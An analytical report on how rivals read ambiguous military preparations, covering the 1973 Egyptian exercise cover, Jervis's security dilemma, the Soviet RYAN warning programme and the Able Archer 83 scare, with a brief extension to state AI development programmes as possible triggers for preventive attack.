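# How ambiguous military preparations are read as imminent attack, and what half-hidden AI preparations might provoke

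## Why military preparations are hard to read

Governments prepare for war far more often than they start one. They hold exercises, call up reservists, move aircraft and send many coded messages, and nearly always the troops then go home. An *ambiguous preparation* is activity that fits both an attack and a harmless purpose. A rival must judge which it is, usually in a hurry and with part of the evidence missing. If the rival wrongly decides the activity is harmless, it is left open to a surprise attack, but wrongly expecting an attack can lead it to mobilise, or even to strike, against a country that had planned nothing.

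On 1 October 1973 Egypt began a large exercise, Tahrir 41, on its side of the Suez Canal. Israeli troops had held the other side since the war of 1967. The Egyptian press said the exercise would end on the 7th. The army called up reserves, cancelled leave and pushed ammunition forward, as an army does in any serious rehearsal. At two in the afternoon on 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked. The exercise was a cover, and few of the participants knew it. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of Israel's intelligence failure, only four of 18 Egyptian colonels whom Israel later captured had known on 4 October that war was coming, and about 95 per cent of the prisoners learned of it on the morning of the attack. A spy among these men, or someone listening to their radio traffic, would mostly have heard talk of an exercise, because the men believed they were on one.

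Egypt had held an exercise that spring and no war had followed. CIA historian Matthew Penney writes in the agency's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) that analysts could reasonably take the new manoeuvres for the same drills as in earlier years, and that President Anwar Sadat had threatened war many times without starting one. Hours before the assault, an American assessment described the exercise as somewhat larger and more realistic than earlier ones but, according to the public radio station WMRA (2013), concluded that the activities "do not appear to be preparations for a military offensive against Israel".

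The opposite may have happened ten years later, when parts of the Soviet military and intelligence services took a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, for the cover of a nuclear attack. The same problem exists around Taiwan today. In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, warned that Chinese manoeuvres around the island had become so frequent that "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025). One drill can also serve several purposes. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise that December as both a rehearsal for isolating Taiwan and a means of political pressure. Chinese activity in the Western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concluded that several separate operations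 had probably overlapped, though headlines had presented them as a single surge.

### Capability and intention

A state's capability is what its forces could do, and its intention is what its leaders mean to do with them. Capability leaves traces that an outsider can photograph, overhear or count. Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987), which draws on her thirty years as a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense, lists the usual questions: whether the adversary is mobilising, whether units have left their home bases for assembly areas, whether the army is requisitioning transport, and how long its forces need to reach full readiness. These questions are about physical things, though analysts can still get the answers wrong.

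A government's intentions are much harder to observe than its military preparations. Grabo points out that a government needs to take very few political steps before it attacks, and that it can fake most of them. Offering talks just before an assault and describing a deployment as an exercise are both old tricks. Sometimes leaders have not yet decided whether to attack. They may ready an army to give themselves the option, then hesitate for weeks, during which even a spy in the cabinet room could report only that they were undecided. Egypt and Syria seem to have settled the day and hour of their attack only about three days before it.

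Before the 1973 war, Israel knew much more about Egypt's capabilities than about its intentions. Ashraf Marwan, a source at the top of the Egyptian state and the previous president's son-in-law, had given it Egypt's order of battle and its plan for crossing the canal. But Israel misjudged whether Egypt would use them. Israeli military intelligence held to a belief known as "the concept", that the Arab states would not start a war because they knew they would lose. Israel's excellent information about Egyptian weakness supported this belief and so made the mistake easier. Sadat, however, did not need to win on the battlefield. As Penney notes, a war that was irrational in purely military terms could make sense as a way to restore Arab prestige and force outside powers to press for a settlement.

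Grabo thinks capability can be evidence of intention. She judges that a sudden, massive build-up beyond any legitimate defensive need makes the use of force probable. That rule would have served Israel well in 1973, but it depends on estimating what the other side needs for defence, which is hard to do reliably. By early October Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring. Israeli analysts thought Syria might be bracing for an Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft three weeks earlier.

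### The security dilemma

A state preparing to defend itself against an attack can frighten its neighbours as much as one planning an attack. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. John Herz coined the term, and his 1950 article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* traced the plight of the atomic age to a much older condition, that of groups living side by side with no higher authority over them. The historian Herbert Butterfield described something very similar in 1951 under the name "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen could overcome their mutual suspicion, but Herz thought that adversaries could learn to see each other's apparent hostility differently. Their disagreement matters because letting a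 rival see more is of little use if nothing it sees can reassure it.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) examines when the security dilemma is most severe. It illustrates the basic problem with the British navy. Britain lived on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, but whatever assurances Britain gave, a fleet that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

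Jervis's answer depends on whether attack has the advantage and whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Together, the two conditions give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | A milder dilemma: states can afford to react slowly |
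| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a rival's choice of weapons gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the minds of its generals, Europe in 1914 came close to the top left corner. Each side believed that the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and knew that the other side believed this too. Nobody thought moving first gave such an advantage at sea, because mines, submarines and coastal guns plainly favoured the defender, and governments that rushed their armies forward let their navies prepare to receive an attack. Trench warfare soon showed that the generals were wrong about the land war. Stephen Van Evera, who defends the theory that war is more likely when conquest is easy, considers false beliefs in the attacker's advantage a more urgent problem than real advantages.

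Telling the two postures apart is harder than the table suggests. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come, can support an attack. Egypt could not have crossed the canal without the missile batteries that kept the Israeli air force off its troops. Jervis accepts that there is no clean line between offense and defense but maintains that many cases are still clear, such as fortifications, which cannot advance on an enemy.

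Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful about the right-hand column, where defence has the advantage. All states there, even greedy ones, have reason to buy defences, so buying them proves nothing about a state's motives. A government that wants to prove its good faith must then make large concessions. Montgomery finds that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive postures differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

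It also matters how much a state would lose by being wrong. Jervis writes that countries that can survive a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". He thought nuclear weapons could have this calming effect if each side's forces could survive a first strike and still retaliate. Vulnerable missiles aimed at other vulnerable missiles would bring back the conditions of 1914 and give leaders much less time to think.

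### Preemptive and preventive attack

A *preemptive attack* is a first strike made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Israel considered one on the morning of 6 October 1973, after its intelligence chief telephoned from London in the small hours with Marwan's warning that war would begin that evening. At a nine o'clock cabinet meeting, Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered a larger call-up of reserves but ruled out a preemptive air strike. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* records that Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had asked Israel not to attack first.

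A *preventive attack* is a strike made now because the attacker expects the other side to become too strong later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel feared the weapons Iraq might make in the years ahead, not an Iraqi assault that week.

Preemption and prevention rest on different evidence. A government decides whether to preempt from signs of what will happen in the coming hours or days, such as loaded aircraft or sudden radio silence, and if it misreads them it may start the war it feared. Prevention rests on a longer-term forecast, which photographs can't confirm or rule out. The distinction blurs once leaders think war is inevitable. Jervis recalls that Bismarck once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let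 the enemy choose the moment. A government that thinks this way may see a neighbor's ambiguous exercise as the occasion it has been waiting for.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning service watches for signs of attack and tells leaders in time for them to act. Grabo dates the American version to the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin prompted analysts to draw up lists of *indicators*, the observable signs that might precede an attack. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, an interagency Watch Committee began meeting weekly and lasted 25 years. Its most useful product was *strategic warning*, which comes early enough for a government to respond. *Tactical warning* comes when the attacking forces are already moving. Grabo insists that both kinds are useless unless the decision-maker believes them.

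An intelligence service can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm. Israel suffered the first kind of failure in 1973. Reservists made up four fifths of its army, and its plans assumed at least two days' notice to mobilise them. Military intelligence had promised five or six days' warning but gave only hours, and on the Golan Heights 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

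False alarms do less harm at first, but they often cause problems later. In 1959 Israel broadcast a call-up of reserves to lure Egyptian aircraft into an ambush. The aircraft stayed away, and the broadcast caused panic at home and alarm abroad. Large call-ups became a sensitive matter afterwards, according to Ynetnews, and Israel did not order another full one until the day of the 1973 attack. Repeated alarms also make people less likely to believe the next one. Hitler repeatedly postponed his offensive in the west during the winter of 1939–40. Most of the warnings that reached the Dutch and the French were true when sent, but neither country had put its forces on alert by 10 May 1940, when the offensive began.

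Historians often add the spring of 1973 to this list. In April Marwan warned that war would come in mid-May. Israel called up some reserves, no war came, and the analysts who had dismissed the danger gained authority. *Enigma* gives this account, but *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes a central part of it and links the call-up to an Independence Day parade. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of false alarms than its fame suggests.

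No threshold for warning eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms. A service that warns on thinner evidence will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, since exercises are common and attacks are rare. Some officials would avoid the choice by always using *worst-case reading*, which means treating an ambiguous preparation as if its most dangerous explanation were the true one. Grabo calls this "totally erroneous" as a rule for warning, because people would soon stop listening to a service that followed it. She does allow that some dangers justify action even when they are unlikely. An estimate in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of a raid on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet.

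Dispersing a fleet in harbour threatens nobody, but other precautions can look threatening. When a country mobilises on a false alarm, its neighbour cannot be sure what the mobilisation means, and Grabo warns that this may deter an undecided enemy or may provoke the strike it was meant to prevent. Waiting is also risky. Chung (2026), in *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*, reported that Taiwanese officials said in June 2026 that constant Chinese air and naval operations would leave their forces less time to respond in a crisis.

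Past cases are also hard to sort into warning successes and failures. Grabo says that the Korean invasion largely surprised the intelligence agencies. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research according to which the agencies gave clear warning, but leaders with other policies in mind did not take it in. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against classifying cases as either successes or failures.

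### Hidden, half-hidden and open

Rivals can see military preparations to varying degrees, which this report groups into three. A preparation is *hidden* when the rival sees none of it, as when Japanese carriers steamed towards Pearl Harbor undetected by the Americans. It is *half-hidden* when the rival sees some signs but not the purpose. It is *open* when the rival sees the activity and can check its purpose, for instance by sending observers who can go where they like. A publicised preparation can still be half-hidden. Egypt announced the Tahrir 41 exercise in its newspapers and Israel watched the build-up from the air, but Israel had no reliable way to check what the exercise was for.

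The same distinctions apply outside armies. Maria Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, want governments to seek strategic warning of new technologies in general, since it may be too late to shape a technology once it is in use. The matching term for artificial intelligence is *AI preparations*, meaning activity that could be meant to gain a decisive advantage over a rival through AI. A secret government project would count, as would a very large training run (the long computation by which a developer builds a new model) if the resulting model might be used to disable a rival's defences as well as to answer customers' questions. An ordinary company's use of a chatbot would not count. Much of this activity is ambiguous in the same way as a military exercise, because a commercial data centre and a military one can hold the same chips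 and draw the same power. But AI preparations may have no clear moment when an attack begins, as there is when troops cross a canal. A government that fears a rival's AI preparations will therefore more often be weighing a preventive attack than a preemptive one, unless it believes that a decisive system is only days from completion.

Military preparations alarm nobody while they stay hidden, and open ones may either reassure a rival or confirm that the threat is real. A rival that sees only part of a preparation knows enough to worry but too little to rule anything out. It may assume the worst explanation or, as Israel did, the most comfortable one, so it is unclear whether a partly hidden preparation is more dangerous than an open one.

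## RYAN: how the Soviet bloc looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack

RYAN was the Soviet bloc's programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. The name is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents write RYaN, or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". Yuri Andropov launched the programme in 1981 as head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, and it continued after he became the country's leader in November 1982. Moscow closed it only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed. The name covers both the orders that sent intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of attack and a computer project meant to assess those signs. Some of the disagreement about RYAN comes from failing to distinguish between the two.

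### Why Moscow feared a surprise

Germany's invasion in June 1941 took the Soviet Union by surprise, although Stalin had received detailed and timely warnings from many sources. He had assumed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts and would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Afterwards he blamed his intelligence services. Benjamin Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 CIA monograph, suggests that Stalin's successors decided it was safer to assume the worst, and that RYAN therefore used an explicit worst-case method. Andropov may also have wanted to protect the KGB from being blamed again, though Fischer admits that nobody can prove this. The leaders had lived through the invasion, but many of the younger officers carrying out RYAN knew of 1941 only as history and tended to think the danger was exaggerated.

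RYAN may owe some of its odder methods to the same period. Stalin distrusted spies and intercepted messages because an enemy could use them to deceive him, so he asked for indirect signs that were harder to fake. His chief of military intelligence proposed watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe. He reasoned that a German army preparing for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and that slaughtering so many sheep would flood the market with cheap meat. But Hitler expected to win by the autumn and made no preparations for winter, so the sign never appeared.

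In 1968 the Soviet Union had itself used manoeuvres by the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance, as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia, where it crushed the reform movement known as the Prague Spring. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), cites this as one example of how Soviet planners commonly used exercises. Soviet officers expected NATO to do the same. When the Pact practised defending against a surprise attack, the exercise always had NATO attacking from a large training manoeuvre before NATO's forces were fully ready, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review of American intelligence files by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that stayed secret until 2015.

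New American missiles made a surprise attack look more feasible. NATO had decided to deploy about 600 Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983. The KGB calculated that a Pershing II fired from West Germany could reach distant targets in the Soviet Union in four to six minutes, while a missile launched from the United States would leave roughly 20 minutes to react. The Pershing II's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. Only two or three Soviet leaders could authorise a nuclear response, and much of the arsenal could not have carried it out in time. Bombers needed hours or days to get ready and most missile submarines were normally in port, so a few days' warning would have been very valuable.

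Fischer adds another possible cause. From mid-February 1981, American aircraft flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, at irregular intervals, to keep Soviet commanders guessing. In August and September, a fleet of 83 allied ships passed undetected through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. On Fischer's account, RYAN used spies to make up for what Soviet radars and satellites had missed. The first flights came only weeks before Andropov's first speech on the subject, but that timing is weak evidence of cause, and the fleet sailed after the programme had begun. Andropov was already gloomy in February 1980, while Jimmy Carter was still president, when he told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that nuclear war might be a real threat.

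### From Andropov's speeches to the orders of February 1983

On 25 March 1981 Andropov told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the international situation was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. He said foreign intelligence must not miss the enemy's military preparations, "its preparations for a nuclear strike", or a real risk of war. On 25 May, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev present, he said much the same, but called this task the intelligence service's main objective and asked for concrete details rather than a general picture. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that collects declassified records, published both texts from the KGB archive in Ukraine.

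Until then the main source for the May speech had been Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985. He said Andropov announced an operation that the KGB would run with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Neither the name RYAN nor the GRU appears in the text of the speech, but the text confirms that Andropov gave the speech and what he wanted, which is the more important part of Gordievsky's account.

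It is less certain whether Andropov expected an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister of state security, that Washington was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting. He added that he might be wrong. The National Security Archive reads the conversation as a sign that he thought a Western attack was at least possible, while Miles reads it as a sign that he thought Washington understood the risks. Andropov's words fit Miles's reading better, but his doubt about his own judgment gave him a reason to keep watching for an attack.

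The KGB gave a special institute until November 1981 to define the task and draft instructions for its stations abroad. The institute asked for more time and did not get it, and some officers later blamed the haste for badly conceived requirements. Andropov pressed the allied services to join in. He went to Prague to complain about the Czechoslovak response. The Czechoslovak interior minister then told his own Politburo, in an emotional talk, that a surprise American attack would come sooner or later. In January 1982 Moscow told the stations to give RYAN a high place in their annual plans.

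The most detailed surviving order is dated 17 February 1983. It was marked "strictly personal" and addressed by name to station chiefs in NATO countries and elsewhere. Gordievsky later smuggled out a copy. The KGB reasoned that even a secret decision to attack would require many people to do things an observer could notice. In a worsening crisis, it expected Western leaders to reach a preliminary decision to strike. NATO governments would then consult each other, and the missiles would follow seven to ten days after the preliminary decision. The KGB warned that the attackers would hide the final stage "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc."

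The order came with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Stations had until June or September 1983 to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war, where the civil defence shelters were, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Two tasks began immediately: watching the government bodies that would be involved in a nuclear war, and watching the counter-intelligence services. Stations had to report on these two at least once a fortnight, even when they had nothing new. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB had never before asked its stations for reports of that kind.

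The order's stated purpose was to lengthen the "period of anticipation" the Soviet Union needed for "retaliatory measures". Fischer thinks this meant preemption. He argues that a government that wanted only to retaliate could wait for the first missiles, so the repeated demand for very early warning suggests a plan to destroy the Pershings before they could be launched. Soviet doctrine did favour striking first once an enemy strike was imminent, so he may be right. But a few days' notice would also have let the Soviet Union send its submarines to sea, disperse its bombers and move its leaders out of Moscow, and the wording fits these precautions equally well.

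### What the stations had to watch

Miles summarises a fuller list of signs from an East German paper of November 1984, covering political and military activity, intelligence work, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to note when secretaries arrived at the White House, whether the car parks were unusually full, whether several former presidents had come to Washington, and whether officials left dinners and balls suddenly and together. An American list in the Advisory Board's review adds the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

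A sign is useful for warning if it is likely when an attack is coming and unlikely otherwise. The signs on the lists varied widely in how well they met that test.

| Sign | What else could produce it | Value as warning |
|---|---|---|
| Blood drives, or a rise in the price of blood | Ordinary donor campaigns | Almost none; British donors gave blood free, so in London there was no price to watch |
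| Mass slaughter of livestock, with meat going into cold storage | Farm prices, disease | Almost none |
| Archives moving to protected stores, museums closing | Building work, routine transfers | Low; an attacker who wanted surprise would avoid it |
| Full car parks and late nights at government offices | Any political crisis | Low alone, but cheap to check |
| Embassies destroying documents in bulk | A local emergency | Fairly high if many embassies do it at once |
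| Unusual activity at nuclear missile depots | Maintenance, exercises | High outside an exercise |
| Changes in the communications that carry nuclear orders | Tests, exercises | High outside an exercise |

The National Security Archive similarly concludes that many of the February 1983 tasks would have been very poor indicators, but that watching communications lines, the people who made nuclear decisions and above all missile depots might have shown whether an attack was near. Some of the weaker tasks probably arose because the GRU watched the West's armed forces, which left the KGB to watch ministries, banks and slaughterhouses.

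The civilian signs also conflicted with the rest of the order, which was based on the assumption that an attack would come in the utmost secrecy, about a week after the decision. A government planning such an attack would be unlikely to empty its museums or slaughter its cattle. Those measures belong to a slow, public slide into war, which would be visible without spies. The absence of the civilian signs was therefore little reassurance to anyone who feared a surprise attack, and their presence meant nothing in a country where blood drives were common.

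The military signs had a different weakness, since they lost much of their value during a NATO exercise. Alert messages, warhead handling and nuclear-release procedures were the best indicators on the list because they are rare on an ordinary day. But a realistic nuclear exercise rehearses all of them, and Moscow had told its officers that the attack would look like an exercise. A sign that the exercise did not imitate would have been more helpful, and Soviet officers had one candidate outside RYAN. A member of the Soviet General Staff recalled that they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed that they would recognise a real order.

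### Alarming reports and their effect in Moscow

None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in the KGB's London station believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky later explained that stations were "required to report alarming information even if they themselves were skeptical of it". The rule had a purpose, since Stalin's services had seen what could happen when someone filtered out bad news. But it meant that Moscow received alarming facts without the opinions of the officers who had found them, and the officers in London usually thought the facts were harmless.

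The KGB's reporting habits made this worse, because cables from the field did not normally name their specific sources. In March 1984 the London station chief had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, which the station had learned about from a British newspaper. The report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the station had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after listening to the BBC. The station also forwarded a story about a local blood donor campaign because it matched an item on the list, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting.

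The Advisory Board saw this as a "self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders demanded more reports, officers sent whatever they could find, and the additional reports worried the leaders further. Headquarters reinforced the cycle by sending its own interpretations to the stations. For example, it described a NATO paper on better crisis communications as a significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack. It also set the allied services something like a contest, in which the KGB came first, the Czechoslovaks second and the East Germans third.

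Most of the detailed evidence for the cycle concerns a single station, London, and Gordievsky, who worked there, was very probably the source for much of it. The best examples date from the spring of 1984, several months after Able Archer 83, so they show how the system could behave, not what reports Moscow received during the exercise. The alarm also did not keep growing. London often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders. By mid-1984 officers sensed that the demands were becoming a ritual. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station raised RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow and got "a strong Russian expletive" in reply. The board thinks that the leaders reconsidered largely because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come. If so, the cycle was real but weak enough that the absence of an attack could end it.

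### The computer model

The Advisory Board also describes a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using in 1979. The model was mainly meant to measure what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of power between the two sides. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so a falling Soviet score was supposed to give warning long before anyone moved a missile.

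The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The board never saw the individual elements, but was told that military and economic specialists had based them on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and the currency reserves. The Politburo received a monthly report.

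The model fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100. Its specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

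The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but censors blacked out the words around it, so readers cannot tell who said this or on what basis. The board cautions that the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans, that no evidence shows the Politburo made contingency plans based on its results, and that its influence on Politburo thinking is unclear. An attack in response to a slow decline in relative power would have been closer to a preventive attack than a preemptive one.

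The weakest part of the scheme was treating superiority as a forecast of attack, since the United States had held a far larger nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked. The model may have been roughly right as a measure of Soviet weakness. Later American simulations suggested that after a surprise strike, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. The remaining 1,500 or so ought to have deterred any American president, but Soviet planners counted that result as failure.

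The board suspects that Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, liked the idea of a machine that turned a confusing balance into a number. Others in the bloc were less impressed. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American warning computers often mistook geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Moscow should be just as wary of a system built by its own scientists. Markus Wolf remarked drily that earlier Soviet plans for computers had often come to nothing (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*).

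### How much RYAN mattered in 1983

Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project when NATO held its Able Archer 83 exercise in November 1983. He relies mainly on the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, especially those of the Stasi. These papers describe RYAN as a scientific study, lasting several years, of how to use computers to analyse intelligence. A KGB research institute ran it, and until early 1985 officials usually called it a "problem" rather than an operation. Mielke, the head of the Stasi, saw a draft catalogue of indicators in 1983 and found it too narrow. At the start of October 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and even then their officials wanted better technology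 before leaders relied on the results.

Miles also quotes Wolf, who called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", and Gordievsky, who said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. But Wolf's low opinion of the programme is a poor guide to how much effort went into it. He said that orders about RYAN were no more open to discussion than any others. Fischer records that Wolf set up a special staff and a round-the-clock situation centre with its own link to Moscow, and made his large network of agents in West Germany available to the Soviets. The agents' first priority was to find out about the Pershing II and cruise missile sites. In 1983 East Germany also built five dispersed command bunkers for its foreign intelligence service.

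Documents from the Soviet side show that RYAN's purpose was a very high priority. The KGB's report for 1981 mentions new measures to prevent the enemy from suddenly starting a war. The report for 1982 says that "primary attention" went to military and strategic questions connected with the danger of a nuclear attack. Viktor Chebrikov, who led the KGB from late 1982, repeated Andropov's instruction to his officers and in September 1984 again called the task the most important part of their work. The chiefs of the Warsaw Pact's military intelligence services gave RYAN top priority at their 1983 conference. A 1988 CIA assessment, which Jones and colleagues cite, concluded that RYAN had grown out of high-level political concern and was not just a project of the intelligence services.

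Most of this is compatible, because an organisation can give a goal the highest priority and still lack a working method for reaching it, and its staff can obey orders that they think foolish. Miles's documents show that the bloc had not agreed how to weigh the signs or built the computer system that was to do it. But the February 1983 order was in force, officers had tasks and deadlines, and reports were going to Moscow, so "research project" describes only part of RYAN. Collecting signs without an agreed way to weigh them may even have been riskier than running a finished system, because headquarters was gathering alarming facts before it had settled on a way to discount the harmless ones.

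The two accounts of the computers are harder to reconcile. The board describes a model in regular use since 1979, while Miles describes one still under development years later. These may be different systems, one comparing national power and the other meant to process the indicators. Fischer gives this some support, reporting that the KGB used an existing program in early 1981 to conclude that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. But the board says that trivial items from the stations ended up in "the data base", as if there were only one. This will probably stay unsettled until historians can use the KGB's own files.

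Taylor Downing, a writer and film-maker, maintains that RYAN persuaded the Soviet leadership to put its nuclear forces on maximum alert, while Miles says that neither the intelligence services nor the politicians would have trusted an unfinished system with such a decision. Downing's account lacks a RYAN report that led to such an order, and the records that Gordievsky smuggled out describe the programme but do not link it to Able Archer 83. However, Miles is too quick to infer what the leaders believed from the unfinished state of the computer system. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that cables from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books, and these could have made a worried reader more worried even without 292 agreed criteria. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland did go on alert that November, but their commanders were watching the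 exercise through their own military channels and could have ordered the alert without RYAN.

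## Able Archer 83: what NATO did, what Moscow saw and what historians dispute

Able Archer was an annual *command-post exercise*, in which headquarters rehearsed decisions and communications with few or no troops in the field. NATO used it to practise the change from conventional to nuclear war. Parts of the Soviet armed forces went on alert around the time of the November 1983 exercise, and historians still disagree about how dangerous the moment was.

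Relations between Washington and Moscow were already very poor. In April and May 1983 three American carrier groups with 40 ships practised all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific, and navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. According to the National Security Archive, Andropov responded with a "shoot to kill" order against any aircraft that entered Soviet territory again. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed off course with 269 people on board, after Soviet commanders took it for a spy plane. NATO was weeks away from installing the first Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov was gravely ill and had not appeared in public since 18 August.

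### The exercise day by day

Able Archer came at the end of Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of NATO exercises built around an imaginary war in Europe. *The 1983 War Scare* (Nate Jones, 2013) includes a summary by the historian of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. In the script, "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, gets new leaders, invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and then attacks "Blue", which is NATO.

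| Date | NATO's script and exercise | Soviet activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 November | Some accounts start the exercise here | On the evening of the 2nd, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on heightened alert |
| 4–6 November | In the script, Orange attacks, Blue declares a general alert and Orange uses chemical weapons | Soviet air forces have stopped all but intelligence flights |
| 7 November | Headquarters begin to play; NATO's commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons | Public holiday for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution |
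| 8 November | The commander requests limited nuclear strikes on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries | On the 8th or 9th, by Gordievsky's account, KGB headquarters sends out an urgent warning |
| 9 November | Simulated first strikes; they fail to stop Orange, and the commander asks to use more | The alert ends, by Miles's account |
| 10–11 November | Political leaders approve; simulated strikes follow on the morning of the 11th and the exercise ends | The flight ban lasts until the 10th |

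Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013) dates the commander's request to 8 November, and the National Security Archive (2016) dates the first simulated strikes to 9 November. The start date of the exercise is less certain. SHAPE and an American air force report written weeks afterwards give 7 November, but a British intelligence summary of March 1984, reprinted by the National Security Archive (2025), gives 2 November. Unredacted, the Archive's blog, corrected the historian Gordon Barrass for using the earlier date.

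The difference matters because the Soviet alert began on the evening of the 2nd. If the headquarters did not begin the exercise until the 7th, the alert cannot have been a reaction to simulated nuclear strikes, which were still a week away. Soviet commanders were probably reacting to preparatory messages, or to an exercise they knew was coming.

### What was new in 1983

According to the British summary, NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats it used for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been at General Alert from the first message. In 1983 they started at normal readiness, and preliminary messages raised them to General Alert one phase at a time. To anyone listening, an exercise that starts at full alert sounds artificial because no real crisis starts there, but one that moves up through the phases produces much the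 same signals as a real mobilisation. The new formats would also have made it harder to compare the traffic with recordings from earlier years.

Other new features were visible from outside. Jones and colleagues report that some American aircraft were used to practise handling nuclear warheads and taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummies. Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters, where they wore gas masks and chemical suits. Officers repeatedly referred to B-52 missions as "strikes". The air force report called these slips of the tongue, but raised the concern that an outsider might infer that the bombers had a nuclear role.

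The largest new element on Jones's list was an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, on 170 flights that crossed the Atlantic in radio silence. The airlift belonged to the earlier part of Autumn Forge, mainly to an annual troop exercise called Reforger. Jones argues that the connection between the exercises is what matters, because real soldiers had just rehearsed a conventional war and the headquarters then rehearsed its escalation to nuclear war in Able Archer. Miles replies that Czechoslovak and East German intelligence could tell the exercises apart and described Able Archer as a command-post exercise without troops.

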